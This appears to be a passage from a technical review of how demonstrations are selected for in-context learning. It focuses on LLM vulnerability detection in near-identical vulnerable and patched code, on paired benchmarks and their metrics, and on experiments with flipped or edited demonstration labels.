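Plain nearest-neighbour selection accounts for 6.6 of the 9.3 points gained over random choice. The more elaborate methods add between 1.5 and 2.7 points, and the best result came from the researchers' own method. The elaborate methods also help where similarity alone fails. On the common-sense questions, where nearest neighbours gave Llama-3.2-3B no advantage over random choice (56.3%), Set-BSR reached 58.5%, ConE 58.4% and TopicK 60.5%.

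None of these tests used code, and the gains seem unlikely to carry over to finding faults. In the bounds-check example, the safe line differs from the faulty query by a single operator, so it covers the same topics and makes the query's text highly predictable. TopicK and ConE would therefore probably favour the same misleading example as an ordinary retriever.

### Measuring usefulness directly

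The robot experiments in *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) test selecting demonstrations using a record of what has worked instead of similarity. A model with 2.9 billion parameters controlled a simulated robot arm and read demonstrations of the task as the arm moved. Each task came with 20 demonstrations, and the researchers varied which five the model could use.

One experiment estimated how much each demonstration raised or lowered a robot's success rate by running the robot with 60 random sets of five demonstrations, ten attempts per set. It then compared three ways of choosing five demonstrations, using new starting positions. Over 19 tasks and 760 attempts per method, the robot succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the five demonstrations estimated to be most useful, 55.7% with the five that looked most like the starting scene, and 55.5% with five random ones.

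This result conflicts less with the experiments on code than it appears to, because all 20 candidates already showed the right task, which gave random choice an advantage it lacks in a large mixed pool. When the researchers substituted demonstrations of a different task, success on the tasks used in training fell from 87.9% to 1.7%. Similarity can often find the right task when the scenes look different, but within a task it was almost unrelated to success, with an average rank correlation of 0.10. In all conditions, the system still picked the most similar moments from its five demonstrations at every step. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing the five demonstrations and is not evidence against using similarity in the later step.

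The five most useful demonstrations were fixed for each task, and they beat sets chosen by similarity for each scene. A developer with labelled code could try the same approach by testing random sets of demonstrations on some queries and keeping the set that does best on others. For the robot, trying ten random sets ten times each and keeping the best achieved about two-thirds of the full gain, with 100 attempts instead of 600. The advantage depended on selecting few demonstrations. With ten of the 20 instead of five, the most useful ones were less than a percentage point ahead of the most similar.

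## Tests on near-identical code with different meaning

Similar demonstrations help when similar cases have the same answer. But a developer may fix a vulnerability by changing only a line or two, which leaves the safe function almost identical to the vulnerable one.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vul-RAG*, print several such pairs from the Linux kernel. One function goes through a list of sets and calls a commit routine on each. The patch, meaning the repair, adds one condition so that the function also skips sets marked as dead:

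```
if (!set->ops->commit)                  vulnerable
if (!set->ops->commit || set->dead)     patched
```

The two versions of the whole function share 26 of their 28 distinct tokens, counting punctuation, so their Jaccard index is 0.93. In another pair, the patch only moves a call up two lines, so it runs before the function releases its locks. Both versions contain exactly the same tokens, so their Jaccard index is 1 and BM25 scores them equally for any query. An edit distance between syntax trees registers the move, but only as a few edits in a function of more than 40 lines. An encoder could in principle detect the change, but the general-purpose encoder that Li and colleagues tested rated most look-alike programs as equivalent even when they behaved differently.

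A retriever will therefore tend to find the same demonstrations for a vulnerable function and for its patched version. When it does, the two prompts differ only in the query, but their correct answers are opposite. If the closest demonstration's label is wrong for the query, as in the bounds-check example, the model has to detect the difference between the two functions itself.

### Paired benchmarks

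Paired benchmarks contain both versions of each function, so they test whether a model can distinguish them. Yangruibo Ding and colleagues introduced the paired test in 2024 with PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on a detection system, PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, and its test set includes 435 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev released in 2023, is smaller but also covers Python. Its validation set has 90 C or C++ functions and 76 Python functions.

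Du and colleagues built a third benchmark, PairVul, from Linux kernel vulnerabilities of the ten most common types. They removed 203 pairs because developers had later changed the patch, so the "safe" version may not have been safe. The final test set has 586 pairs, and another 2,317 pairs serve as a pool.

A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. It can also flag both, clear both, or get them the wrong way round. Suppose a model ignores the difference and flags every function with probability $p$. It then gets a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, and reverses a pair equally often. Half of its alarms are right, so its precision is 0.5. Its recall is $p$, which gives

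$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot 0.5\cdot p}{0.5+p}=\frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

A model that answers "vulnerable" every time has an F1 of 0.667, although its accuracy is 0.5 and it gets no pair right. If it flags only a tenth of the functions, its F1 falls to 0.167, but its accuracy is still 0.5 and it is no worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones.

Real models show the same pattern. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on six paired sets in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which both versions were flagged, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs. In an extreme case, Kaniewski and colleagues ran GRACE with Llama-3.1-8B on PrimeVul's pairs and found an F1 of 0.67 but a share of correct pairs of 0.00.

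The share of correct pairs can also mislead, since coin-flipping gets 25% of them right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. This net score is zero on average for any model that ignores the difference, whatever its value of $p$. On complete pairs, it equals twice the accuracy minus one. Accuracy is therefore a better guide than F1 when a study reports no pair results.

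### Neighbours, mistakes and combinations of the two

Hannan, Ni and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour selection on near-identical code with different meaning in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025). They used two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B (2025) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024), and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version). The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no" answers.

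Their retriever embeds each function with a code encoder from Salesforce and takes the 20 pool items with the highest cosine similarity to the query. They compared it with a method that ignores similarity, Learn-from-Mistakes, which works as follows:

1. Starting without demonstrations, the model classifies the functions in the training set one by one.
2. Whenever it is wrong, that function joins the prompt with its correct label and stays there for the rest of the scan.
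3. A random draw of 20 of these mistakes becomes the fixed set of demonstrations for all queries.

The idea is that a function the model misjudges has more to teach it than one it already gets right. Hannan and colleagues also combined the two methods in three ways. Combination 1 starts the scan for mistakes with five random examples in the prompt. Its final set consists of these five, five mistakes and the query's ten nearest neighbours. Combination 2 starts the scan for mistakes with the query's five nearest neighbours in the prompt and fills the remaining 15 places with mistakes. Combination 3 collects ten mistakes in a scan that also starts with five random examples, then keeps all 15 in the prompt while it scans the query's 20 nearest neighbours for further mistakes. (The published settings for combination 3 ask for ten demonstrations in total, fewer than the 15 it starts with, so the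 size of its final set is unclear.)

The next table gives accuracy, then F1, on SVEN's 76 Python functions. The Gemma and Qwen results are averages of five runs, and the GPT-5-mini results are from a single run.

| Demonstrations | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 / 0.565 | 0.705 / 0.591 | 0.763 / 0.780 |
| Random | 0.558 / 0.584 | 0.616 / 0.514 | 0.789 / 0.784 |
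| Mistakes | 0.500 / 0.644 | 0.500 / 0.667 | 0.776 / 0.790 |
| Neighbours | 0.634 / 0.625 | 0.792 / 0.775 | 0.895 / 0.889 |
| Combination 1 | 0.553 / 0.579 | 0.787 / 0.785 | 0.882 / 0.880 |
| Combination 2 | 0.632 / 0.622 | 0.697 / 0.729 | 0.895 / 0.892 |
| Combination 3 | 0.521 / 0.663 | 0.600 / 0.707 | 0.803 / 0.805 |

Nearest-neighbour demonstrations clearly helped on SVEN's Python functions, raising GPT-5-mini's F1 from 0.780 without demonstrations to 0.889. The model classified 68 of the 76 functions correctly, compared with 60 when the demonstrations were random. A difference of eight functions in one run would be weak evidence alone, but accuracy rose for all three models. The functions cover only four types of vulnerability, so the nearest neighbours probably often showed the relevant type.

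On a sample of 100 pairs from PrimeVul, neighbours made little difference:

| Demonstrations | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 / 0.472 | 0.500 / 0.004 | 0.535 / 0.617 |
| Random | 0.522 / 0.422 | 0.503 / 0.304 | 0.560 / 0.577 |
| Mistakes | 0.516 / 0.336 | 0.500 / 0.667 | 0.550 / 0.521 |
| Neighbours | 0.527 / 0.571 | 0.483 / 0.104 | 0.555 / 0.582 |
| Combination 1 | 0.543 / 0.659 | 0.473 / 0.383 | 0.575 / 0.588 |
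| Combination 2 | 0.516 / 0.666 | 0.455 / 0.404 | 0.555 / 0.578 |
| Combination 3 | 0.500 / 0.663 | 0.499 / 0.663 | 0.555 / 0.594 |

With neighbours as demonstrations, Qwen's F1 was 0.104 on PrimeVul and 0.075 on SVEN's C code. Without demonstrations it was lower, at 0.004 and 0.000, because Qwen answered "no" almost every time. It still did so with neighbours, flagging about 15 of the 200 PrimeVul functions. Hannan and colleagues describe the scores with neighbours as a significant degradation, but the neighbours mostly failed to help Qwen rather than harming it.

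Random demonstrations gave Qwen a higher F1, 0.304 on PrimeVul and 0.345 on SVEN's C code, but only because it flagged more functions. It flagged about 22% of the PrimeVul functions, and flagging 22% at random would give an F1 of 0.31. Its accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.51 on both sets, whether it had no demonstrations, random ones or neighbours. GPT-5-mini did slightly better than chance on PrimeVul, but its results with neighbours and with random demonstrations differed by only one function.

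Hannan and colleagues conclude that choosing demonstrations has limited impact for C and C++, but their results on DiverseVul, a set of unpaired C and C++ functions, partly contradict this. Qwen's accuracy on DiverseVul was 0.497 without demonstrations, 0.599 with random ones and 0.659 with neighbours. The programming language therefore does not fully explain the limited impact, and near-identical pairs may be a large part of the difficulty. However, the other two models were no more accurate on DiverseVul with neighbours than without demonstrations, so this evidence comes from Qwen alone.

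### High F1 scores from answering "yes"

Hannan and colleagues also conclude that the combined methods are more robust than neighbours or mistakes alone. They cite Gemma on DiverseVul, where the three combinations had F1 scores of 0.658, 0.667 and 0.663, compared with 0.472 without demonstrations. But always answering "vulnerable" would score 0.667, and the combinations mostly made Gemma give that answer more often. It flagged between 87% and 98% of the vulnerable functions, while its accuracy fell from 0.619 without demonstrations to 0.548, 0.515 and 0.499.

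The same applies to Gemma with all three combinations on PrimeVul, and to Qwen with combination 3. Hannan and colleagues call Learn-from-Mistakes's F1 of 0.667 misleadingly high for this reason, but they do not apply the same reasoning to the combined methods. High recall is valuable in some uses, where missing a vulnerability does far more harm than a false alarm, but a developer can get perfect recall without a model by flagging everything.

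On Python, the combinations of neighbours and mistakes have both high F1 and high accuracy. But their best results are almost the same as those for neighbours alone, so the mistakes added little.

On NodeMedic, a set of JavaScript packages, 137 of 189 test cases are vulnerable, so answering "yes" every time gives an accuracy of 0.725 and an F1 of 0.840. Gemma with Learn-from-Mistakes had exactly these scores, up from an F1 of 0.574 without demonstrations. With neighbours, its accuracy was 0.758 and its F1 was 0.854, which is about six more correct answers than always answering "yes". GPT-5-mini did no better with neighbours (accuracy 0.788) than with random demonstrations (0.794).

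Another experiment suggests where the bias comes from. Hannan and colleagues ran the model over the training set five times with 20 random demonstrations in the prompt. They then built one set of 20 demonstrations from functions the model got wrong every time and another from functions it got right every time. The table gives the share of vulnerable test functions that each model flagged.

| Data set | Gemma, mistakes | Gemma, successes | Qwen, mistakes | Qwen, successes |
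|---|---|---|---|---|
| NodeMedic | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| SVEN, C | 0% | 96% | 0% | 91% |
| DiverseVul | 100% | 30% | 98% | 37% |
| PrimeVul | 3% | 89% | 86% | 3% |
| SVEN, Python | 45% | 62% | 72% | 44% |

In the first four rows, switching from mistakes to successes pushed the answers strongly in the opposite direction. Label copying would explain this. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything during the scan is wrong mainly about safe functions, so its mistakes mostly have the label "no" and its successes the label "yes". If it then repeats the most common label in its prompt, the two sets lead to opposite answers. A model that mostly answers "no" during the scan would show the reverse pattern, which could explain why Gemma and Qwen moved in opposite directions on PrimeVul. Counting the labels in these sets would test this explanation. The effect is weakest on SVEN's Python code,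 where the models were also best at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones.

### What the answer depends on

Even when neighbours improve accuracy, the model may not be responding to the vulnerable code. Hannan (2026), in *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*, a master's thesis that extends the earlier paper, examined this with integrated gradients. The method estimates how much each token of the prompt contributes to the answer. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $e$ the embeddings of the whole prompt, and $F$ the model's score for its answer, the contribution is

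$$a_i=e_i\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha e)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

The calculation scales the prompt up from all zeros ($\alpha=0$) to its real values ($\alpha=1$) and averages the score's sensitivity to token $i$ along the way.

Hannan applied this to Qwen with neighbours as demonstrations, on Python and JavaScript code, and examined the 50 tokens with the largest contributions. In SVEN and PyVul, a second collection of paired functions, the vulnerable tokens were those that the patch changed. In NodeMedic, they were the places where untrusted input reaches a dangerous call. The table covers vulnerable functions that Qwen flagged correctly. The shares of the whole prompt, calculated from the average token counts, are what we would expect if the top 50 were chosen at random.

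| Data set | Demonstrations, share of prompt | Demonstrations, share of top 50 | Vulnerable tokens, share of prompt | Vulnerable tokens, share of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVul, Python | 77% | 48% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| SVEN, Python | 75% | 48% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PyVul, JavaScript | 82% | 53% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| NodeMedic | 71% | 44% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Hannan stresses that roughly 40% to 52% of the top 50 tokens come from the demonstrations and fewer than 2% from the vulnerable code. However, demonstrations make up about three quarters of the prompt, so they are under-represented in the top 50. Vulnerable tokens are rare in the prompt, so a small share is expected, but their share is no larger than random selection would give. They were slightly more common in the top 50 when Qwen got the answer wrong.

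The average rank of the vulnerable tokens across the whole prompt may be weakly connected to whether the model answers correctly. On PyVul's Python functions, the average vulnerable token ranked 787th of about 1,787 when Qwen was right and 1,004th when it was wrong. The other data sets show a difference in the same direction.

These results give reason to doubt that a correct answer from Qwen reflects a correct diagnosis, at least for this 7-billion-parameter model, but they do not prove that its answers did not depend on the vulnerability. Many patches add a missing check, and the method cannot assign a contribution to tokens that are absent from the vulnerable version. Earlier research that Hannan cites also found that integrated gradients often fail to identify the code on which a model's prediction depends.

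### Retrieving causes and fixes instead of code

If raw code demonstrations help so little, a retriever could supply explanations of past vulnerabilities instead. Vul-RAG, which Du and colleagues first released in 2024, does this in three stages.

GPT-3.5 generates the entries in the pool from 2,317 vulnerable functions and their patches. For each function, it describes what the code is for, what caused the vulnerability and how the patch removed it. It then replaces specific names with general descriptions, so that "without `&dev->ref` initialization" becomes "without proper reference counter initialization".

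For a new function, a language model writes a similar description of purpose and behaviour. BM25 then searches the pool three times, using the code, the purpose and the behaviour, and keeps the ten best items from each search. Vul-RAG merges the three lists by adding up reciprocal ranks:

$$\mathrm{score}(k)=\sum_{t}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_t(k)}$$

An item that comes first for code and fourth for purpose but does not appear in the list for behaviour scores $1+1/4+0=1.25$.

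Vul-RAG gives the language model the ten highest-scoring items one at a time. For each item, the model decides whether the new function shows the same cause, and then whether it already contains the fix. Vul-RAG flags the function as soon as it finds a cause without the fix, and clears it if none of the ten items leads to a flag. Checking for the fix allows it to distinguish a patched function from its vulnerable version.

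Du and colleagues tested this on PairVul with models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the share of correct pairs, then accuracy. The middle column shows results for prompts that contain similar code from the pool.

| Model | Plain prompt | Similar code | Vul-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.61 |
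| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.07 / 0.52 | 0.09 / 0.54 | 0.26 / 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 / 0.51 | 0.05 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.61 |

(The paper names DeepSeek-V2 in one place and DeepSeek-R1 in another, so the last row may compare two models.)

Similar code gave no consistent benefit. Vul-RAG raised the share of correct pairs by 16 to 24 percentage points, to between 0.26 and 0.32. Random guessing would reach 0.25, so these shares alone are weak evidence. The accuracies are stronger evidence, because they correspond to net scores of 0.16 to 0.22, compared with 0.00 to 0.04 for the plain prompt. The improvement is therefore real, although an accuracy of about 60% is still low.

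The same check casts doubt on a smaller gain. When GPT-4o was asked to explain the code before answering, its share of correct pairs rose from 0.08 to 0.20, but its accuracy rose only from 0.50 to 0.52. It also flagged 48% of functions instead of 77%, and a model that splits its answers more evenly gets more pairs right by chance.

In one case, a written description of a flaw helped GPT-4o where example code did not. A kernel function removes a device without cancelling pending work, which may later use memory that the kernel has already freed. Even with retrieved code that had the same flaw, and the patch for that code, GPT-4o answered that the function was not vulnerable. When given a written description of the cause and the fix instead, it answered correctly for both the vulnerable and the patched version.

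Some of Vul-RAG's gain over prompting with raw similar code may come from extra computation. Vul-RAG has the model answer up to two questions about each of up to ten items, with step-by-step reasoning, whereas the prompt with similar code contains only one question.

Vul-RAG's advantage held up in an independent test. Kaniewski and colleagues ran several systems on PrimeVul's pairs with the same open models. Across the five models that worked with every system, Vul-RAG got an average of 20% of pairs right, compared with 8% for each of two systems that retrieve similar labelled functions and 3% for GRACE.

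They then tested Vul-RAG under ideal conditions by building its pool from the test pairs themselves, so that it contained a description of each vulnerability and its fix. The share of pairs that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B got right rose from 22% to 66%. Across the models tested, the share averaged 51% and ranged from 13% for Llama-3.2-3B to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026. This setup would be cheating in practice, but it separates retrieval quality from the model's ability to use what it retrieves. Better retrieval could help a great deal, but some models fail even when given the right explanation.

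### How stronger models do

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk reported results for several frontier models. They showed each model one function at a time, without demonstrations, and took the majority verdict from three runs. The table covers 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and other sources, and includes the small Qwen3-8B for comparison.

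| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 and the fewest correct pairs. Qwen3-8B appears to beat Opus 4.8 on correct pairs, but it also got both verdicts wrong on far more pairs. When Opus gave the two versions different verdicts, both were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B. The frontier models can therefore detect some of the decisive differences, but they usually give both versions the same verdict.

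These percentages are not an upper limit for AI systems. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2026 system that got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 pairs right by having several AI agents first work out what the code is supposed to do. Developers have since released stronger models, and a real security review would also give a model the rest of the project and tools to run the code. Some pairs may be impossible to judge from the function alone, because whether it is vulnerable depends on the code that calls it. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs.

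*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, reports a much higher figure, with GPT-4.1 getting 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs. GPT-4.1's score is so far above those of newer models that the test itself probably differed. *TREAT* makes paired functions a separate task from single functions. If the model sees both versions together, it only has to decide which is the patch, and that is considerably easier than judging a function alone.

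### Three explanations for the failures

When similar demonstrations do not help on near-identical code, the cause could be the retriever, the way the model uses labels, or how well it understands the code. Each explanation predicts a different result if an experimenter changes the prompt.

| Explanation | Change to the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding misses the decisive token | Replace the neighbours with demonstrations of the same fault and its fix | Many more correct pairs |
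| The model copies the neighbours' labels | Swap the labels and leave the code alone | The answers swap too |
| The model cannot judge the code | State the exact cause and fix | Still few correct pairs |

Retrieval is certainly part of the problem, because the large gain that Kaniewski and colleagues got from an ideal pool shows that the model often doesn't receive the right information. But their pool contained written explanations, so the gain does not show that better-chosen code would work as well. A simpler check would count how many of the demonstrations retrieved for a vulnerable function are also retrieved for its patched version. If nearly all are the same, the embedding does not capture the difference between the two functions.

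Copying is consistent with the opposite effects of mistakes and successes, and with Lyu and colleagues' finding that models tend to repeat the label of a near-identical demonstration. It explains Qwen's failure with neighbours on PrimeVul less well. PrimeVul's training set also consists of pairs, so a query's neighbours probably include both versions of many functions, one labelled "yes" and the other "no". If the labels were roughly evenly mixed, copying the majority would not lead to "no" almost every time. Qwen also gave that answer without demonstrations, which suggests that "no" was its default and the neighbours did not change it.

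The best explanation for the smallest models' results is that they cannot judge the code. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, got only 13% of pairs right even when the cause and fix were spelled out. Qwen3.6-27B got 73% right under the same conditions, so an inability to judge the code cannot fully explain its results.

A model may also hold information that does not affect its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of open models with up to 36 billion parameters. For pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in 78% of cases, compared with 64% for a baseline that used only word frequencies. On the full set of pairs, for which they compared methods in six models, the models' own verdicts ranked the versions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time. But when a patch removed code instead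 of adding it, the typical probe's accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise added code, such as an extra check, more than vulnerability itself.

Running all three changes on the same model and pairs would show how much each explanation contributes. Neither Hannan and colleagues nor Du and colleagues swapped the labels of retrieved neighbours, so copying is the explanation with the least direct evidence on paired code.

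## Experiments that alter the demonstrations

Replacing one retriever with another changes the demonstrations' code, names, length and labels all at once. To find out which of these a model uses, researchers keep the same demonstrations and change one property. In the bounds-check example, they could keep the safe candidate's code and change its label from "safe" to "faulty". If the model's answer about the query then changes, the new label caused it, because the rest of the prompt is the same.

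### Random and flipped labels

The first experiments of this kind altered labels, on ordinary text instead of code. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones, which lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations drawn at random.

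Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. With ordinary prompting, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points. Removing either the labels or the inputs left the models about as accurate as with no demonstrations, or less accurate. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and what format to use.

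But some random labels are right by chance, about eight of 16 when there are two classes. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. The averages also hide some large effects, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentiment in financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a reply by Junyeob Kim and colleagues (2022), showed that models are sensitive to labels in some settings.

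In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels in six two-class tasks, with 32 demonstrations per prompt. They scored predictions against the correct labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels scores below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from 2022, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all were flipped. Reversing every answer would have brought it down to 9.7%, so the model reversed most of them.

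The two results are compatible, because random labels in a two-class task flip only about half of the correct ones. Suppose a learner considers only the normal task and one with the labels swapped, and expects 90% of labels to be right for whichever task applies. Each correct label then favours the normal task by 9 to 1, and each wrong label favours the swapped task by 9 to 1. Eight correct and eight wrong labels cancel out, so the learner keeps its initial belief, which usually favours the normal task. Sixteen wrong labels favour the swapped task by $9^{16}$ to 1, enough to overcome almost any initial belief. Min and colleagues' main experiment therefore tested whether models can do the task without information from the labels, while Wei and colleagues tested whether models follow labels that contradict their prior knowledge.

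Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two abilities task recognition and task learning. To measure task learning alone, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and removed the instructions, so a model could succeed only by learning which number went with which kind of input. Over 16 data sets, small models did this badly, but the largest versions of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT did it well when they had 32 demonstrations. Scores with random labels stayed flat as models grew, while scores with correct labels rose. Random labels therefore lower scores more in larger models, which limits how far Min and colleagues' result applies to models larger than most of theirs.

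Whether a model learns flipped labels depends on more than its size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters learned them on some tasks, which makes a sharp size threshold unlikely. Training also matters. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM, a Google model from 2022, scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, while versions trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability to follow flipped labels.

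A more recent small model falls between the two extremes. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, eight film reviews labelled by sentiment as demonstrations. Its accuracy was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. The flipped labels stopped the model from classifying sentiment reliably but did not make it reverse its answers consistently. When the task was to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, flipping the labels lowered accuracy only from 78.4% to 71.6%.

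Wrong labels in a demonstration pool are therefore a real risk, and the evidence from small models around 2022 understates it. The risk is greater for retrieved demonstrations because they resemble the query.

### Labels on similar demonstrations

Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did far more harm when the demonstrations were nearest neighbours of the query than when they were chosen at random. Anhao Zhao, Jinlan Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, tested the extreme case on eight models, from the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to Falcon-40B. They put a copy of the query among six demonstrations and gave it either the correct label or a wrong one. On tasks that the models recognised, the wrong label made accuracy lower than it was without any similar demonstration. When none of the demonstrations resembled the query, randomly replacing their labels made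 little difference.

Smaller models tended to repeat the copy's wrong label, while larger ones relied more on their own knowledge. Lyu and colleagues instead found more copying in GPT-NeoX than in the smaller GPT-J, but they used the channel method, which makes copying easier. Anhao Zhao and colleagues also found more copying in larger models on tasks that the models did not recognise.

Another experiment compared similarity of meaning with similarity of wording. It used three types of demonstration: one close to the query in meaning but not in words, one that shared its words but had the opposite meaning, and one chosen at random. Each type had a different, unrelated word as its label, so the model's output showed which demonstration it had followed. The demonstration with a similar meaning had slightly more influence than the one with similar wording, and both had much more than the random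 one. A demonstration that shares the query's wording can therefore influence the answer even when its meaning is opposite, as when one is a vulnerable function and the other is its patch.

A retriever can also return neighbours that all have the same label. Ming Liu tested this case in *In-Context Fixation* (2026), using six models with up to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Given a description such as "barks, fetches sticks", the model had to answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0% with eight "cat" labels and 42% when one of the eight demonstrations had the label "dog" instead.

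The test sets had only 20 to 100 items per model, and the task was artificial. In one instruction-tuned model, a chat format reduced the gap between uniform and balanced labels to 18 points. Even so, a fault detector whose retrieved neighbours are all labelled "safe" may be unlikely to answer "faulty", regardless of the code. A simple precaution would be to reserve a place in the prompt for the closest neighbour with the opposite label.

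### Correct demonstrations that do harm

Demonstrations can lower accuracy even when all of their labels are right. Qiu and colleagues edited the inputs of demonstrations and made sure that each answer was still correct for its edited input. They used three kinds of task:

- For sentiment, they reversed the meaning and updated the label. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", with the label "negative". Each prompt had 32 demonstrations.
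- For logic, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises but kept the reasoning and the answer. Each prompt had eight demonstrations.
- For arithmetic, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of marbles in a problem about how many there are. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and they tested only Llama-2 models.

Qiu and colleagues edited demonstrations but not the queries. The table gives accuracy by the share of demonstrations edited, and it uses the harder sets for logic and arithmetic. Llama-2 dates from 2023, Llama-3.1 from 2024, and Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 from 2026.

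| Task and model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-4-2B | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
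| Logic, Qwen3.5-27B | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-2-7B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 28.2 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-2-70B | 53.4 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 55.9 |

Small models' scores fell substantially, mostly when at least three quarters of the demonstrations were edited. Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% on sentiment without any demonstrations, far better than with a full set of correct but edited ones. The largest recent models' scores fell by almost nothing on any of the tasks they were tested on.

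To check whether the edits had simply confused the models about the task, Qiu and colleagues replaced the sentiment inputs with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", and kept an instruction in the prompt that named the task. With all 32 inputs replaced, Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 95.1%, while Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-9B scored 100%. Irrelevant demonstrations were therefore much less harmful than relevant but misleading ones.

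The sentiment edits would hardly change which demonstrations an ordinary retriever selects. The original and edited sentences had an average Jaccard index of 0.87 and a cosine similarity of 0.92. When BM25 ranked both versions of the pool for the same queries, 93% of its top eight choices were the same. In another test, the edited sentences were less similar to the originals, and accuracy fell less when only a small share of the demonstrations was edited.

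Qiu and colleagues use these results to separate a demonstration's correctness from its utility. A demonstration is correct if its answer is right for its input. Its utility is the change in error when it is removed from the prompt:

$$\Delta R_Q(D,i)=R_Q(D\setminus i)-R_Q(D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $i$ is one of them, and $R_Q$ is the model's error rate on queries of type $Q$. A demonstration that raises the error rate from 8% to 10% has a utility of −0.02. Utility depends on the queries and on the other demonstrations in the prompt, so no demonstration in a pool has a fixed utility. The experiments edited demonstrations in groups and did not measure the utility of individual ones.

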